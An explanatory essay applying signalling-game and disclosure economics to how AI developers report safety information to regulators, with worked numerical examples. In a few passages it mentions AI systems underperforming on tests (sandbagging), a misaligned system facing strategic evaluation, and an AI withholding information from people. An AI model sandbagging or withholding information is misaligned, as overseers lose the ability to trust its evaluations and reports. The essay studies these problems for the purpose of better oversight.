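# Disclosing Safety Information to an Overseer Who Cannot See It

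## The approval problem and the kinds of statement a developer can make

Information is asymmetric when one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not. Safety approval is a standard case. Drug companies see their trial data, and chemical manufacturers see their toxicology results, before any regulator does, and they usually want approval whatever the data show. Economists have built formal models of such problems since the 1970s, at first for job markets and insurance, and researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence.

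AI developers know far more about their systems than their overseers do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their systems did on internal tests, but much of this never leaves the company. Companies keep some of it secret for ordinary commercial reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, adds that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise and that their voluntary arrangements for sharing information with the US government already face hurdles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores the safety policies AI companies publish, describes one such arrangement. The developer says it aims to tell the authorities when a system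 reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk, but it would decide what to tell them after learning how serious the problem was.

### The approval game

The simplest model of this has two players. The *developer* knows, or can find out, the hazards of its system and wants approval. The *overseer* does not know them and has to approve or refuse; a regulator is a public overseer. They play in this order:

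1. Chance makes the system safe or hazardous. (Game theorists call chance "nature" and treat it as a player with no interests.)
2. The developer learns which it is. The overseer does not.
3. The developer sends a message, which may be a claim, a file of test results or nothing at all.
4. The overseer approves or refuses, and both collect their payoffs.

Economists call this a signalling game. In the survey *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) traces the idea to Michael Spence's model, in which workers use education to signal ability that employers cannot observe directly.

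A set of invented numbers makes the problem concrete. Suppose that 5% of systems are hazardous and that both players know this. The payoffs are:

| | Safe system (95%) | Hazardous system (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | overseer +1, developer +1 | overseer −9, developer +1 |
| Overseer refuses | both 0 | both 0 |

The developer's payoff is the same in both columns, and that is where the trouble starts.

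Let $q$ be the probability the overseer assigns to the system being hazardous. Approval is worth $(1-q) \times 1 - q \times 9$, or $1 - 10q$, and refusal is worth 0, so the overseer approves only if $q$ is 10% or less. With no information beyond the 5% base rate, it approves everything and gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on average. If it could see what the developer sees, it would approve the 95 safe systems in every hundred, refuse the other five, and get 0.95 on average. The developer's information is therefore worth 0.45 to the overseer, which is the 5% chance of a hazardous system multiplied by the loss of 9 from approving one.

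Given what the overseer knows here, approving blindly is the right decision, even though it lets every hazardous system through.

The value of information depends a good deal on the base rate. If 20% of systems were hazardous, the overseer would refuse everything and get 0, while full knowledge would bring it 0.80. In that case, the overseer's ignorance hurts developers with safe systems, because it refuses them along with the rest. Information is worth most, 0.9, when the base rate is exactly at the 10% threshold and the overseer is indifferent between approving and refusing.

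A developer loses little on average by promising full disclosure before it knows what it has built, but it can lose much more by keeping that promise later. In the 5% example, the promise lowers its expected payoff by only 0.05, because it would win approval 95% of the time instead of always. Once it has learned that its system is hazardous, keeping the promise lowers its payoff by the full 1. A developer could therefore make the promise sincerely and later want to break it.

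### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

The developer's *type* is what it privately knows. The example has two types, safe and hazardous, and so assumes that the developer is certain about its own system. Real developers are less sure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can't always predict what behaviours will emerge in training, and that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in use. A more realistic type would be "our tests found a problem" or "our tests found nothing". Suppose, for illustration, that internal tests catch 80% of hazardous systems and never raise a false alarm. Even if the developer reported the results with perfect honesty, the overseer would get 0.86 rather than 0.95, because one system in a hundred would have a hazard that the tests missed and the developer therefore couldn't disclose.

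The overseer's *belief* is the probability it gives to each type. It starts at the base rate, also called the prior, and after a message it should move according to Bayes' rule: of all the developers who would send this message, what fraction are hazardous? Say that every developer with a safe system reports "safe", and that a developer with a hazardous one reports "safe" with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise admits the hazard. Then

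$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{report of "safe"}) = \frac{0.05\,\lambda}{0.95 + 0.05\,\lambda}.$$

If nobody lies ($\lambda = 0$), the report brings the belief down to zero. If every hazardous developer lies ($\lambda = 1$), the belief stays at 5% and the report has no value. If half of them lie, the belief is about 2.6%. The overseer's average payoff is $0.95 - 0.45\lambda$, so the 0.45 that information could add shrinks as $\lambda$ rises. The report's value depends on how the overseer expects hazardous developers to behave and whether that expectation is correct, not on the report's wording.

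In an *equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best available given the other's, and beliefs follow from the strategies wherever they can. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists four requirements. The receiver must hold some belief after every possible message. Its action must be the best one given that belief. The sender's message must be the best one given how the receiver will act. And the belief must obey Bayes' rule after any message that some type of sender actually sends. In the paper's game a human sends the messages and a machine receives them, but the definitions apply here too.

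Suppose a developer can report whether its system is safe but has no way to back up the report. If the overseer believed every report, a developer with a hazardous system would get 0 by admitting the hazard and 1 by claiming safety. It would therefore claim safety, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If instead both types of developer say "safe" and the overseer approves based on the base rate, neither player can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

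That second case is a *pooling* equilibrium, in which all types act alike and the overseer learns nothing. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types act differently, so the overseer can infer the type from the message. In the example, the overseer's belief stays at 0.5 under pooling and rises to 0.95 under separation. In intermediate cases, a message changes the belief but does not fully reveal the type.

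The definition says "wherever they can" because Bayes' rule does not always determine what the overseer should believe. Suppose that both types of developer always submit a safety report, and one day a developer submits none. To apply Bayes' rule, the overseer would need the fraction of silent developers who are hazardous, but this equilibrium has no silent developers, so the fraction is zero divided by zero. The overseer still has to believe something. If it would take silence as proof of hazard, developers keep reporting; if it would infer nothing from it, they might stop. As Sobel explains, signalling games tend to have many equilibria because beliefs after unexpected messages are free in this way, and theorists have proposed extra conditions to choose among them. A prediction about disclosure therefore often depends on which beliefs the theorist has allowed.

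### Four ways for information to reach the overseer

So far, the message in step 3 has been vague. Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) classify messages by whether the message itself changes anyone's payoff and whether every type can send every message.

*Cheap talk* is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check, so a developer with a hazardous system can say exactly what a developer with a safe one says. An example is a press release stating that a system "meets the highest safety standards". In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose action affects them both, and ends up revealing only the range in which the truth lies. How much the sender can reveal through talk depends on how closely their interests align. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*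 (2024) show that with common interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, while with directly opposed interests talk conveys no information. The approval game falls between these cases, since developer and overseer both want a safe system approved and disagree only about whether to approve a hazardous one.

*Verifiable evidence* is information that the developer can withhold but cannot fake. A hazardous developer can't produce the document that a safe one could, but it can stay silent, and the overseer then has to decide what to infer from the silence. In some conditions overseers treat silence as bad news until every developer discloses, which economists call unravelling. Some evidence can prove a claim in only one direction. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but can't prove that she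 has no more, because she might be holding back. The same is true of dangerous capabilities in AI. A demonstration proves that a system can do something, but a poor score does not prove that it can't, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which systems underperformed in tests, a pattern known as sandbagging. For this kind of hazard, danger is easier to prove than safety, which is the opposite of what a developer would want when trying to prove its system safe.

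A *costly signal* is an action that costs a developer with a safe system less than one with a hazardous system, so that only the safe developer finds it worth taking. For example, suppose approval is worth 1, and a long programme of public stress tests costs a safe developer 0.3 and a hazardous one 1.2, because the hazardous one has to keep repairing faults and starting over. If the overseer approves only developers who complete the programme, the safe developer completes it and keeps 0.7, while the hazardous one stays away because it would lose 0.2. But in the 5% example, the safe developer would do better in the pooling equilibrium, where nobody runs the programme, the overseer approves everyone, and it keeps the full 1. Sobel remarks that with two types, pooling may be the more plausible outcome as the bad type becomes rare. Costly signals look more promising where the overseer refuses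 by default, because there a safe developer can use the programme to gain approval it would not otherwise get.

In policy writing, "costly signals" has a second meaning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term in a brief on AI policy for statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, such as a public commitment to test a system. These signals help an audience judge whether a government or company will keep its word, but they reveal a hidden hazard only if the sender has promised to reveal it.

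An *audited report* is a claim that is checked at least some of the time by the overseer or someone working for it, so lying is risky. An *audit* is a costly check that reveals, perhaps with error, whether the report was true. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and verifiable evidence as the two ends of a scale and places reports like these between them. In its model, a sender of type $t$ who claims to be type $t'$ loses $k\,C(t', t)$, where $C$ grows with the size of the lie and $k$ scales the loss. At $k = 0$ the model is pure cheap talk, and as $k$ becomes very large senders come close to telling the truth. The loss can come from random checks with penalties, as in taxation, from the labour of falsifying records, or from a plain dislike of lying. In the approval game, a hazardous developer gains 1 from a successful lie, so the rate of checks and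 the size of the fine must together outweigh that gain to deter lying.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of an AI company as rigorous third-party work that evaluates the developer's systems and practices against standards and verifies its safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The access is the important part of the definition, because a table of test results is cheap talk to an overseer who can only read it, but much closer to verifiable evidence if the overseer can rerun the tests on the same system. Which of the four categories a document belongs to therefore depends on what the overseer can do with it.

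### Who the informed party is

"Developer" has so far meant a single company, but several companies may know about the same hazard, for instance because they train similar systems and run into the same failure. An overseer can then compare their reports, but the companies can also agree to keep quiet.

The informed party can also be an AI system. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models an evaluator who tests a system that may be aligned or misaligned and then decides whether to deploy it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that knows the state of the world and chooses whether to reveal all, part or none of it to people who know only the prior odds. Those people trust what the AI tells them, so the model covers withholding but not lying.

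Whether the overseer gets any of the missing 0.45 depends on the answers to three questions, no matter who holds the information. Does a single developer disclose a hazard when doing so means losing the approval? If several parties know about the same hazard, can the threat of punishment for lying or concealment keep them all reporting truthfully? Can the overseer check reports about things it cannot observe itself?

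## One developer: claims, evidence and silence

When both types of developer say "safe", the overseer learns nothing, and in the 5% example no other wording would help it. Suppose two statements, say "safe" and "probably safe", led to different chances of approval. Both types want approval equally, so both would make the statement with the better chance and neither would make the other. Every statement that developers actually make must therefore give the same chance of approval. The overseer's beliefs after these statements must average to the 5% base rate, so at least one statement leaves its belief at 5% or lower, and it approves after that one. It must then approve after all of them, as it would have done without asking.

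With a base rate of 20%, the same reasoning leads the overseer to refuse everything. The overseer can't avoid this by announcing a rule in advance, such as leniency for developers that volunteer small faults, because both types would say whatever the rule rewards.

A developer's claims become informative when it would lose from a bad approval. Suppose that releasing a hazardous system would cost its developer an amount $L$ in lawsuits and lost customers, so that approval is worth $1 - L$. If $L$ is greater than 1, the developer would rather be refused, so it tells the truth. If 60% of hazardous developers are in this position and the other 40% lie, a report of "safe" lowers the overseer's belief that the system is hazardous to about 2.1%. The overseer's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.77, even if it doesn't know which developers would lie.

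### Partly shared interests

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of strategic information transmission applies when the two sides disagree only about how much caution a hazard deserves. In the standard worked example, the hazard $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer wants safeguards of strength $t$, and the developer wants slightly weaker ones of strength $t - b$. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strength and the strength it wants.

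Exact reporting fails here. If the overseer believed every number it heard, the developer would always report $b$ too low. But two broad statements can survive. Let "low" cover hazards from 0 to $a$, and "high" cover the rest. The overseer responds to each statement with the middle of its range, which is $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. A developer whose hazard is exactly $a$ must be indifferent between the two statements, so its ideal has to lie halfway between the two responses:

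$$a - b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = \frac{1}{2} + 2b.$$

If $b$ is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7 and the overseer sets safeguards of 0.35 or 0.85. A developer with a hazard of 0.8 prefers a safeguard of 0.7, so it reports "high" because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. If $b$ is 0.05, the developer can credibly make three different statements, with cutoffs at about 0.53 and 0.87. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1 and the overseer learns nothing from the developer's statements.

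The ranges differ in width. When a developer wants weaker safeguards, the reassuring statement is always the vaguest one, while an admission of serious hazard is fairly precise. All of this depends on the developer wanting stronger safeguards for worse hazards. In the approval game, it wants the same thing whatever it knows, so even a coarse statement fails.

### Bonds

A developer can post a bond by depositing a sum $B$, which it forfeits if the system causes harm while the bond is in force. The bond can be a costly signal in Spence's sense, meaning that it costs a safe developer less than a hazardous one.

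Suppose a hazardous system causes visible harm in that time with probability 60%, and a safe one with probability 2%, through bad luck or mistaken blame. The bond then costs the hazardous developer $0.6B$ on average and the safe one $0.02B$. If approval is worth 1 to each, any bond between about 1.7 and 50 deters the hazardous developer but not the safe one. With a bond of 2, the safe developer expects to lose only 0.04, which is far cheaper than a long programme of tests, because it usually gets its money back.

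The bond has to be much larger when harm is rare or slow to appear. If only 3% of hazardous systems cause visible harm before the bond expires, the bond has to exceed 33 times the value of approval. Few companies could deposit that much, and for the worst hazards the required bond may be more than any company could pay.

A warranty works similarly, because the seller pays when the product fails. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) models a seller who knows a product's chance of breakdown but can't prove it to buyers. A full warranty leaves buyers equally well off whether or not the product breaks, so they don't need to know its quality. If a seller offers less, buyers suspect the worst, since only a seller with a poor product would gain from doing so. In equilibrium, good and bad sellers both offer full warranties, and buyers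 never learn which sellers are good. Grossman contrasts this with Spence's 1977 model, in which better firms reveal their quality by offering larger warranties.

In the approval game, full cover would insure the overseer and also keep developers of hazardous systems from applying. They would be liable for all the damage, which is far more than approval is worth to them. Grossman assumes, however, that buyers can't affect the chance of breakdown. Users of an AI system can, so a developer that loses its bond whenever somebody misuses the system is paying partly for other people's conduct.

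### Why silence can count as bad news

Evidence that a developer can withhold but not fake changes the game much more. Take five hazard levels, from 0 (harmless) to 4, all equally likely. Every developer can prove its own level for free. The overseer restricts deployment in proportion to the hazard it expects, so each developer wants that estimate to be as low as possible. Start with everyone silent:

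| Levels still silent | Overseer's estimate after silence | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | none |

At the end, only the worst developers are silent, and their silence gives them away.

In any equilibrium, only developers at the highest risk level can stay silent. If developers at two or more levels stayed silent, the overseer's estimate after silence would be an average of those levels, which is higher than the lowest of them. A developer at that lowest level would then do better by proving it. So at most one level can stay silent, and it has to be the highest, because if silence indicated a lower risk, the developers at the highest level would stay silent too.

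Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) trace this unravelling result to Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published it in 1981, in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. Vague statements don't help the developer either. Grossman gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. If the seller truthfully labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Similarly, if a developer truthfully reported "hazard no greater than 3", the overseer would conclude that the hazard is exactly 3.

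If the argument held everywhere, a law against lying would be enough and nobody would need a law requiring disclosure. It relies on a good many assumptions:

- The developer has the evidence, and the overseer knows that it does.
- Disclosing costs nothing.
- Somebody can check the evidence. (Grossman's example of a claim that fails this is that a product will "make the buyer happy".)
- The developer knows what the overseer wants to see.
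- The overseer reads silence with full suspicion, which is a claim about behaviour that experimenters have tested.
- Every improvement in the overseer's belief brings the developer a better decision.

Stocken (2012), in *Strategic Accounting Disclosure*, surveys such models and concludes that a firm's disclosure policy depends on its environment. The overseer has to ask which of these assumptions fail for the developer it oversees.

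### Where unravelling stops

The approval game violates the last assumption because the overseer can only approve or refuse, so a developer that already expects approval gains nothing by improving the overseer's opinion of it. Suppose every developer in the 5% example can prove its type, but all of them stay silent. The overseer's belief stays at 5%, so it approves, and no developer has a reason to speak. With the same evidence available, there is also an equilibrium in which the overseer refuses silent developers, the safe ones show their proof, and the overseer gets 0.95. At a base rate of 20%, the silent equilibrium disappears because the overseer would refuse everyone if all stayed silent, so safe developers would speak up.

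Shishkin and colleagues work out how much a seller can hide when buyers have only a few options. In one of their examples, quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer purchases only if she expects at least 0.75. If quality is at least 0.5, the seller proves that and says no more. Products in that range average exactly 0.75, so she buys. Half of all products sell, compared with a quarter under full disclosure, and she would have rejected half of those sold if she had known their true quality. Sellers of the better products could prove more, but they have no need to because their products already sell. Unravelling returns if the buyer can purchase any fraction of the product. This suggests that an overseer able to vary the scale or conditions of a release would learn more than one that can only approve or reject it.

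Disclosure also has a price. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out in simplified form, a firm pays $c$ to disclose, and it does so only if its news is good enough to be worth the cost. The cutoff $T$ satisfies

$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T],$$

where $x$ is the firm's value. The left side is what a firm at the cutoff gets by disclosing, and the right side is the average value of the silent firms. If $x$ is instead a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely and a cost of 10, the cutoff is 20. Developers below it stay silent and the overseer treats them as 10s. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses.

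The cost of disclosure may be the work of producing evidence, or the value of what rivals learn from it. An overseer can reduce the cost of informing rivals by receiving evidence in confidence. Smith also proves that where this model has two equilibria, no firm does worse in the one with less disclosure, and the silent firms do better. Firms in an industry may therefore share an interest in keeping their customs of silence.

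#### Does the developer have evidence at all?

For safety testing, the first assumption on the list is probably the one whose failure matters most. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, considered managers who may have no information and can't prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no information.

In the running example, let $e$ be the probability that a developer holds conclusive evidence about its system. Safe developers that have evidence show it. The silent group then contains all the hazardous developers and those safe developers that have nothing to show, so the probability of hazard after silence is

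$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,(1 - e)}.$$

The overseer approves as long as this is 10% or less, which is true when $e$ is at most $10/19$, or about 53%.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Probability of hazard after silence | Decision on silent developers | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | approve | 0.50 |
| 30% | 7.0% | approve | 0.50 |
| 50% | 9.5% | approve | 0.50 |
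| 60% | 11.6% | refuse | 0.57 |
| 80% | 20.8% | refuse | 0.76 |
| 100% | 100% | refuse | 0.95 |

Better testing doesn't help the overseer until more than half of developers have evidence, because until then the overseer approves everyone. Above that point, the overseer's payoff is $0.95e$, which rises steadily with the share $e$ of developers who have evidence. Developers with safe systems but no evidence lose out, because the overseer now refuses them. When 80% of developers have evidence, 19 of every 100 systems are safe but refused.

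The same thing happens with graded decisions. Smith shows that the cutoff for disclosure rises with the share of uninformed managers but always stays below the average value. If safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and one developer in five has no results, informed developers with scores below about 31 keep quiet. Smith thinks the model suits pharmaceutical firms better than earnings forecasts, because outsiders don't know when trial results arrive, whereas a firm surely knows something about its own earnings. AI developers fall between the two. An overseer can assume that a large company has tested its system somehow, but not that it has tested for a particular hazard.

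#### An audience that may want something else

Philip Bond and Yao Zeng give another reason for silence, summarised in *Silence is Safest* on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Their sender dislikes risk and doesn't know what the audience wants. A developer could be in this position if it has measured how capable its system is but doesn't know whether its report will be read by an investor who likes capability or a regulator who fears it. If the system scores −1, 0 or +1, and the investor rewards the score while the regulator rewards its opposite, disclosing either extreme gives the developer +1 or −1, depending on who reads the report. If developers with either extreme score stay silent, the reader expects a score of 0 on average, so silence gives the developer 0 for certain, which a cautious developer prefers to risking −1.

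Both parts are necessary. If the developer cared only about its average payoff, one could again rank developers by how much they gain from disclosure, and unravelling would resume. The model predicts silence at both extremes and disclosure in the middle, and Bond and Zeng cite a finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings. The argument is weak for a private report to a single safety regulator, because the developer knows what the regulator wants. It applies better to documents that customers and investors will also read.

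### Choosing not to look

A developer can also avoid disclosing bad results by not testing. Suppose that in the 5% example the developer initially knows no more than the overseer and can run a perfect test for free. The law requires it to disclose any result, and the overseer approves untested systems because the base rate is low. Testing would cut the developer's chance of approval from 100% to 95%, so it doesn't test. The overseer loses information worth 0.45 to it, even though the developer withholds no results.

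If the base rate were 20%, the overseer would refuse untested systems. A test would then give the developer an 80% chance of an approval it could not otherwise get, so the developer would pay up to 0.8 for a test. Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing therefore depends heavily on what happens to developers that haven't tested.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies this problem for firms selling to consumers. Each firm decides whether to pay to learn its product's expected harm $h$ and then sets a price. In an invented example, let $h$ be 0 or 4 with equal probability, and let the firm's profit be $(10 - h)^2/4$, where $h$ here is the harm that buyers expect.

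If firms must disclose what they find, a firm that doesn't investigate earns 16, because buyers expect a harm of 2. A firm that investigates earns 25 or 9, which averages 17, so it would pay up to 1 for the information. If firms may keep quiet and half of them investigate, buyers expect a harm of about 2.7 from every silent firm, because they know some are hiding bad news. A silent firm then earns 13.4. A firm that investigates earns 25 if the news is good and 13.4 if it is bad, or 19.2 on average. The information is now worth 5.8 to the firm, partly because it can hide bad news and partly because the suspicion caused by firms that do so lowers the earnings of those that don't investigate.

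Polinsky and Shavell prove in general that information is worth more to firms when disclosure is voluntary, so more of them investigate. Under a duty to disclose, however, buyers learn the bad news that firms have, and they don't mistake an untested product for a bad one. Either rule can be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker, though, for an overseer concerned with hazards, because developers disclose only the good news from their extra investigation and keep any hazards secret. The case would be stronger if developers quietly repaired the hazards they found, but the model leaves this out because its firms choose their level of care before they learn the harm.

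Firms can also investigate too much. In the example above, the information is worth 2 to society (the gain if products sold at cost and buyers knew the harm), but firms allowed to stay silent will sometimes pay nearly three times that to get it. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information before a sale. He concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep quiet if they are to look for useful information at all. A developer seeking approval is much more like a seller.

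Earlier research found that a duty to disclose leads to the best outcome when sellers and buyers start out equally informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that this is no longer true when sellers know more than buyers before investigating, and that a voluntary rule is better under some conditions. This case is more realistic for developers, who usually have suspicions about their systems before any formal test.

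#### Liability and penalties

Liability can make the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure less important. Under strict liability, a firm must compensate buyers for all harm, whether or not it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then don't care about the risk, and both disclosure rules give the same result. If buyers can also reduce the harm by using the product carefully, the firm will want to disclose even bad news so that they take care. If firms are liable only for carelessness, they take proper care and escape liability, so the original problem comes back. Strict liability, like a bond, also requires a firm that can pay.

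Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes buyers damages if they discover that it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. This is probably because the damages go to the buyers, who will therefore pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing. If so, a fine paid to the state would not have this effect.

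#### Should the firm or the regulator investigate?

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, ask who should investigate a product's potential harm. In their model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and researching its safety, so more safety research lowers the chance that the product succeeds. The regulator acts only after the product reaches the market. It can investigate, impose a fine if somebody has proved harm, or try to ban the product, with or without proof. The product can't easily be modified.

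If the regulator can learn about harm cheaply, the firm should do no investigation and concentrate on development. If learning is costly for the regulator, as it may be with a new technology, the firm should do some of the investigation. The firm's share should be smaller when the product is more valuable, because more is lost if development fails.

Good regulation after release discourages the firm from investigating its own product. When expected harm is modest, the efficient regulator leaves an unexamined product on the market, so the firm doesn't investigate, because proving harm would only bring a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products, but the firm still doesn't investigate. Fines must take the firm's entire profit to give the regulator the right incentive to investigate, so the firm would gain nothing by avoiding the ban.

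Figueroa and colleagues find a way to make the firm investigate only where expected harm exceeds the product's benefit to consumers. In that case, the rules can limit the regulator's own investigations, let it ban products without proof of harm, and leave the firm some profit after it reveals a problem. Where expected harm is smaller, no combination of the tools in their model makes the firm investigate. The model assumes that whatever the firm learns becomes public, so these results cover only the decision whether to investigate. A firm that could hide its findings would face different incentives.

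The 5% example has the same difficulty. If the overseer refused every untested system, the developer would have a reason to pay up to 0.95 for a test, and the overseer would get 0.95 instead of 0.5. But if a developer submitted an untested system anyway, the overseer would do better on average by approving it. The overseer therefore has to commit to refusing, through law or reputation, and developers have to believe it. Drug approval works roughly this way, with companies paying for the trials that the regulator uses to decide.

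### Adding a duty to test

One reply to the worry about ignorance is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle, saying that if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should make them disclose everything they find. A duty to test would also help with the doubt that Dye described, because developers could no longer be silent for lack of results, and $e$ would move towards 100%. Safe developers would then want to show their results even if no law required it, at least where the overseer refuses those who don't.

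The reply first requires a regulator that knows what to test for. Polinsky and Shavell point out how narrow existing duties are. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't make them test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. The dangers of these products are well understood. For a new AI system, the regulator would have to list hazards that perhaps nobody has seen yet, and a developer could run every test on the list and avoid all others.

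The regulator must also judge how much testing is worth its cost, and the firm knows that cost better than the regulator does. It must also find out whether the firm is withholding results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm knows nothing, while the state can sometimes discover what a firm knows because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If the regulator lacked such powers, a developer could run the required test in private, repeat it until the system passed, and submit only the last result.

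## Approval based on tests the developer pays for

When the law requires every developer to take the same test, the overseer learns only from the results. If testing is voluntary and expensive, the overseer can also learn from which developers choose to take the test. A developer that expects to fail has less reason to pay for a test than one that expects to pass, so the decision to take it can be a costly signal even before there are any results.

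*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows when this signal is reliable. Its main example is drug approval, where a "bad" product is a drug that the company knows doesn't work. The same reasoning covers hazards if "bad" means hazardous and passing the test means showing that the system is safe.

### When a bad developer applies

Suppose a trial costs $10 million. A drug that works passes 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time, by luck. If approval brings $100 million, the company with a bad drug expects to earn $5 million and pay $10 million, so it stays out. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to earn $50 million for the same $10 million, so it applies. In general, a bad developer applies when

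$$\alpha R > C,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a bad product passes, $R$ is the profit from approval and $C$ is the cost of the test. With these numbers, the profit at which it starts to apply is $200 million.

Now suppose there are 20 bad drugs for every good one. If the profit is $100 million, only companies with good drugs apply, so the overseer can infer from the application alone that the drug works. If the profit is $1 billion, every company applies, so the overseer can rely only on the trial, and 56% of the drugs it approves are bad.

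In the $100 million case, only good drugs reach the trial, so the overseer knows that the 20% of applicants that fail also have good drugs. It would like to approve these drugs, but if companies expected that, those with bad drugs would apply too. The overseer therefore has to commit to its pass mark in advance and keep to it, much as it had to commit to refusing untested systems.

In the $1 billion case, the overseer can make the test harder. If a bad drug passes only 0.5% of the time, its developer expects to lose $5 million and does not seek approval. The overseer could also charge an application fee that brings the total cost above $50 million, which a company with a good drug would still pay.

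Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to simplified versions of the rules at the FDA, the US drug regulator. They put the cost of the final trials at $50 million, which is deliberately low because a company that was bluffing would choose small, cheap trials. The table shows the expected profit, in millions of dollars, from submitting a placebo:

| What approval requires | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
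|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −1 | +444 | +4,890 |

The FDA's usual standard is close to the top row, which deters bluffing except for the most profitable drugs. The bottom row is looser than that, but Bates and colleagues point out that the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers that refuse to pay for a weak drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive. The $100 billion column is also extreme, since they base it on drugs with sales of that size, and profits are lower than sales.

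For AI, the main obstacle may be that tests cost little compared with the profit from approval. If approval is worth $10 billion and the test costs $10 million, the test deters a developer with a hazardous system only if that system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

#### Developers that aren't sure

The model also assumes that developers know what they have. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, drop this assumption and ask what an application reveals about the developer's own estimate. Let $q$ be the probability that the developer gives to its product being bad. In the $100 million example, a developer that cares only about average profit applies if

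$$0.05\,q + 0.80\,(1 - q) \ge \frac{10}{100},$$

which holds whenever $q$ is at most 93%. So a developer that knows its product is bad stays out, but one that gives it a 7% chance of working applies. If every applicant were that doubtful, 47% of approved products would be bad.

This weakens the signal a good deal. A stricter test helps. If a bad product passed only 0.5% of the time, the worst case would fall from 47% to about 4%. But with the same amount of data, a good product would pass about 46% of the time instead of 80%, assuming normally distributed results. Shi and colleagues also allow for developers that dislike risk, as most companies seem to, and this caution keeps out more of the doubtful products.

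### A reward that grows with the evidence

As a remedy, Bates and colleagues propose limiting what a developer can earn according to how strong its evidence is. They measure strength with an *e-value*, a number $E$ that the overseer computes from the test results. $E$ is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the product is bad. The developer pays $C$ for the trial and receives a licence to earn at most $C \times E$. A developer with a bad product can then expect to earn no more than it paid, so it has nothing to gain by applying.

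The developer chooses the formula for $E$ before the trial. In the simplest formula, $E$ is $1/\alpha$ after a pass and 0 after a failure. With a $10 million trial, a pass at the 5% level allows earnings of up to $200 million, and a pass at the 1% level allows up to $1 billion. A developer with a billion-dollar market will choose the 1% test if it believes its product works. The overseer doesn't need to know how large the market is, because the developer picks the right level of strictness itself. At the 1% level, a good drug would pass about 56% of the time, and the developer would need about 62% more data to get back to 80%.

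The overseer also does not need to know how common bad products are. Bates and colleagues prove that a set of licences gives the overseer the best worst-case outcome if and only if no bad developer can profit from any of them. If bad developers could profit from even one licence, the overseer would lose when nearly every candidate was bad.

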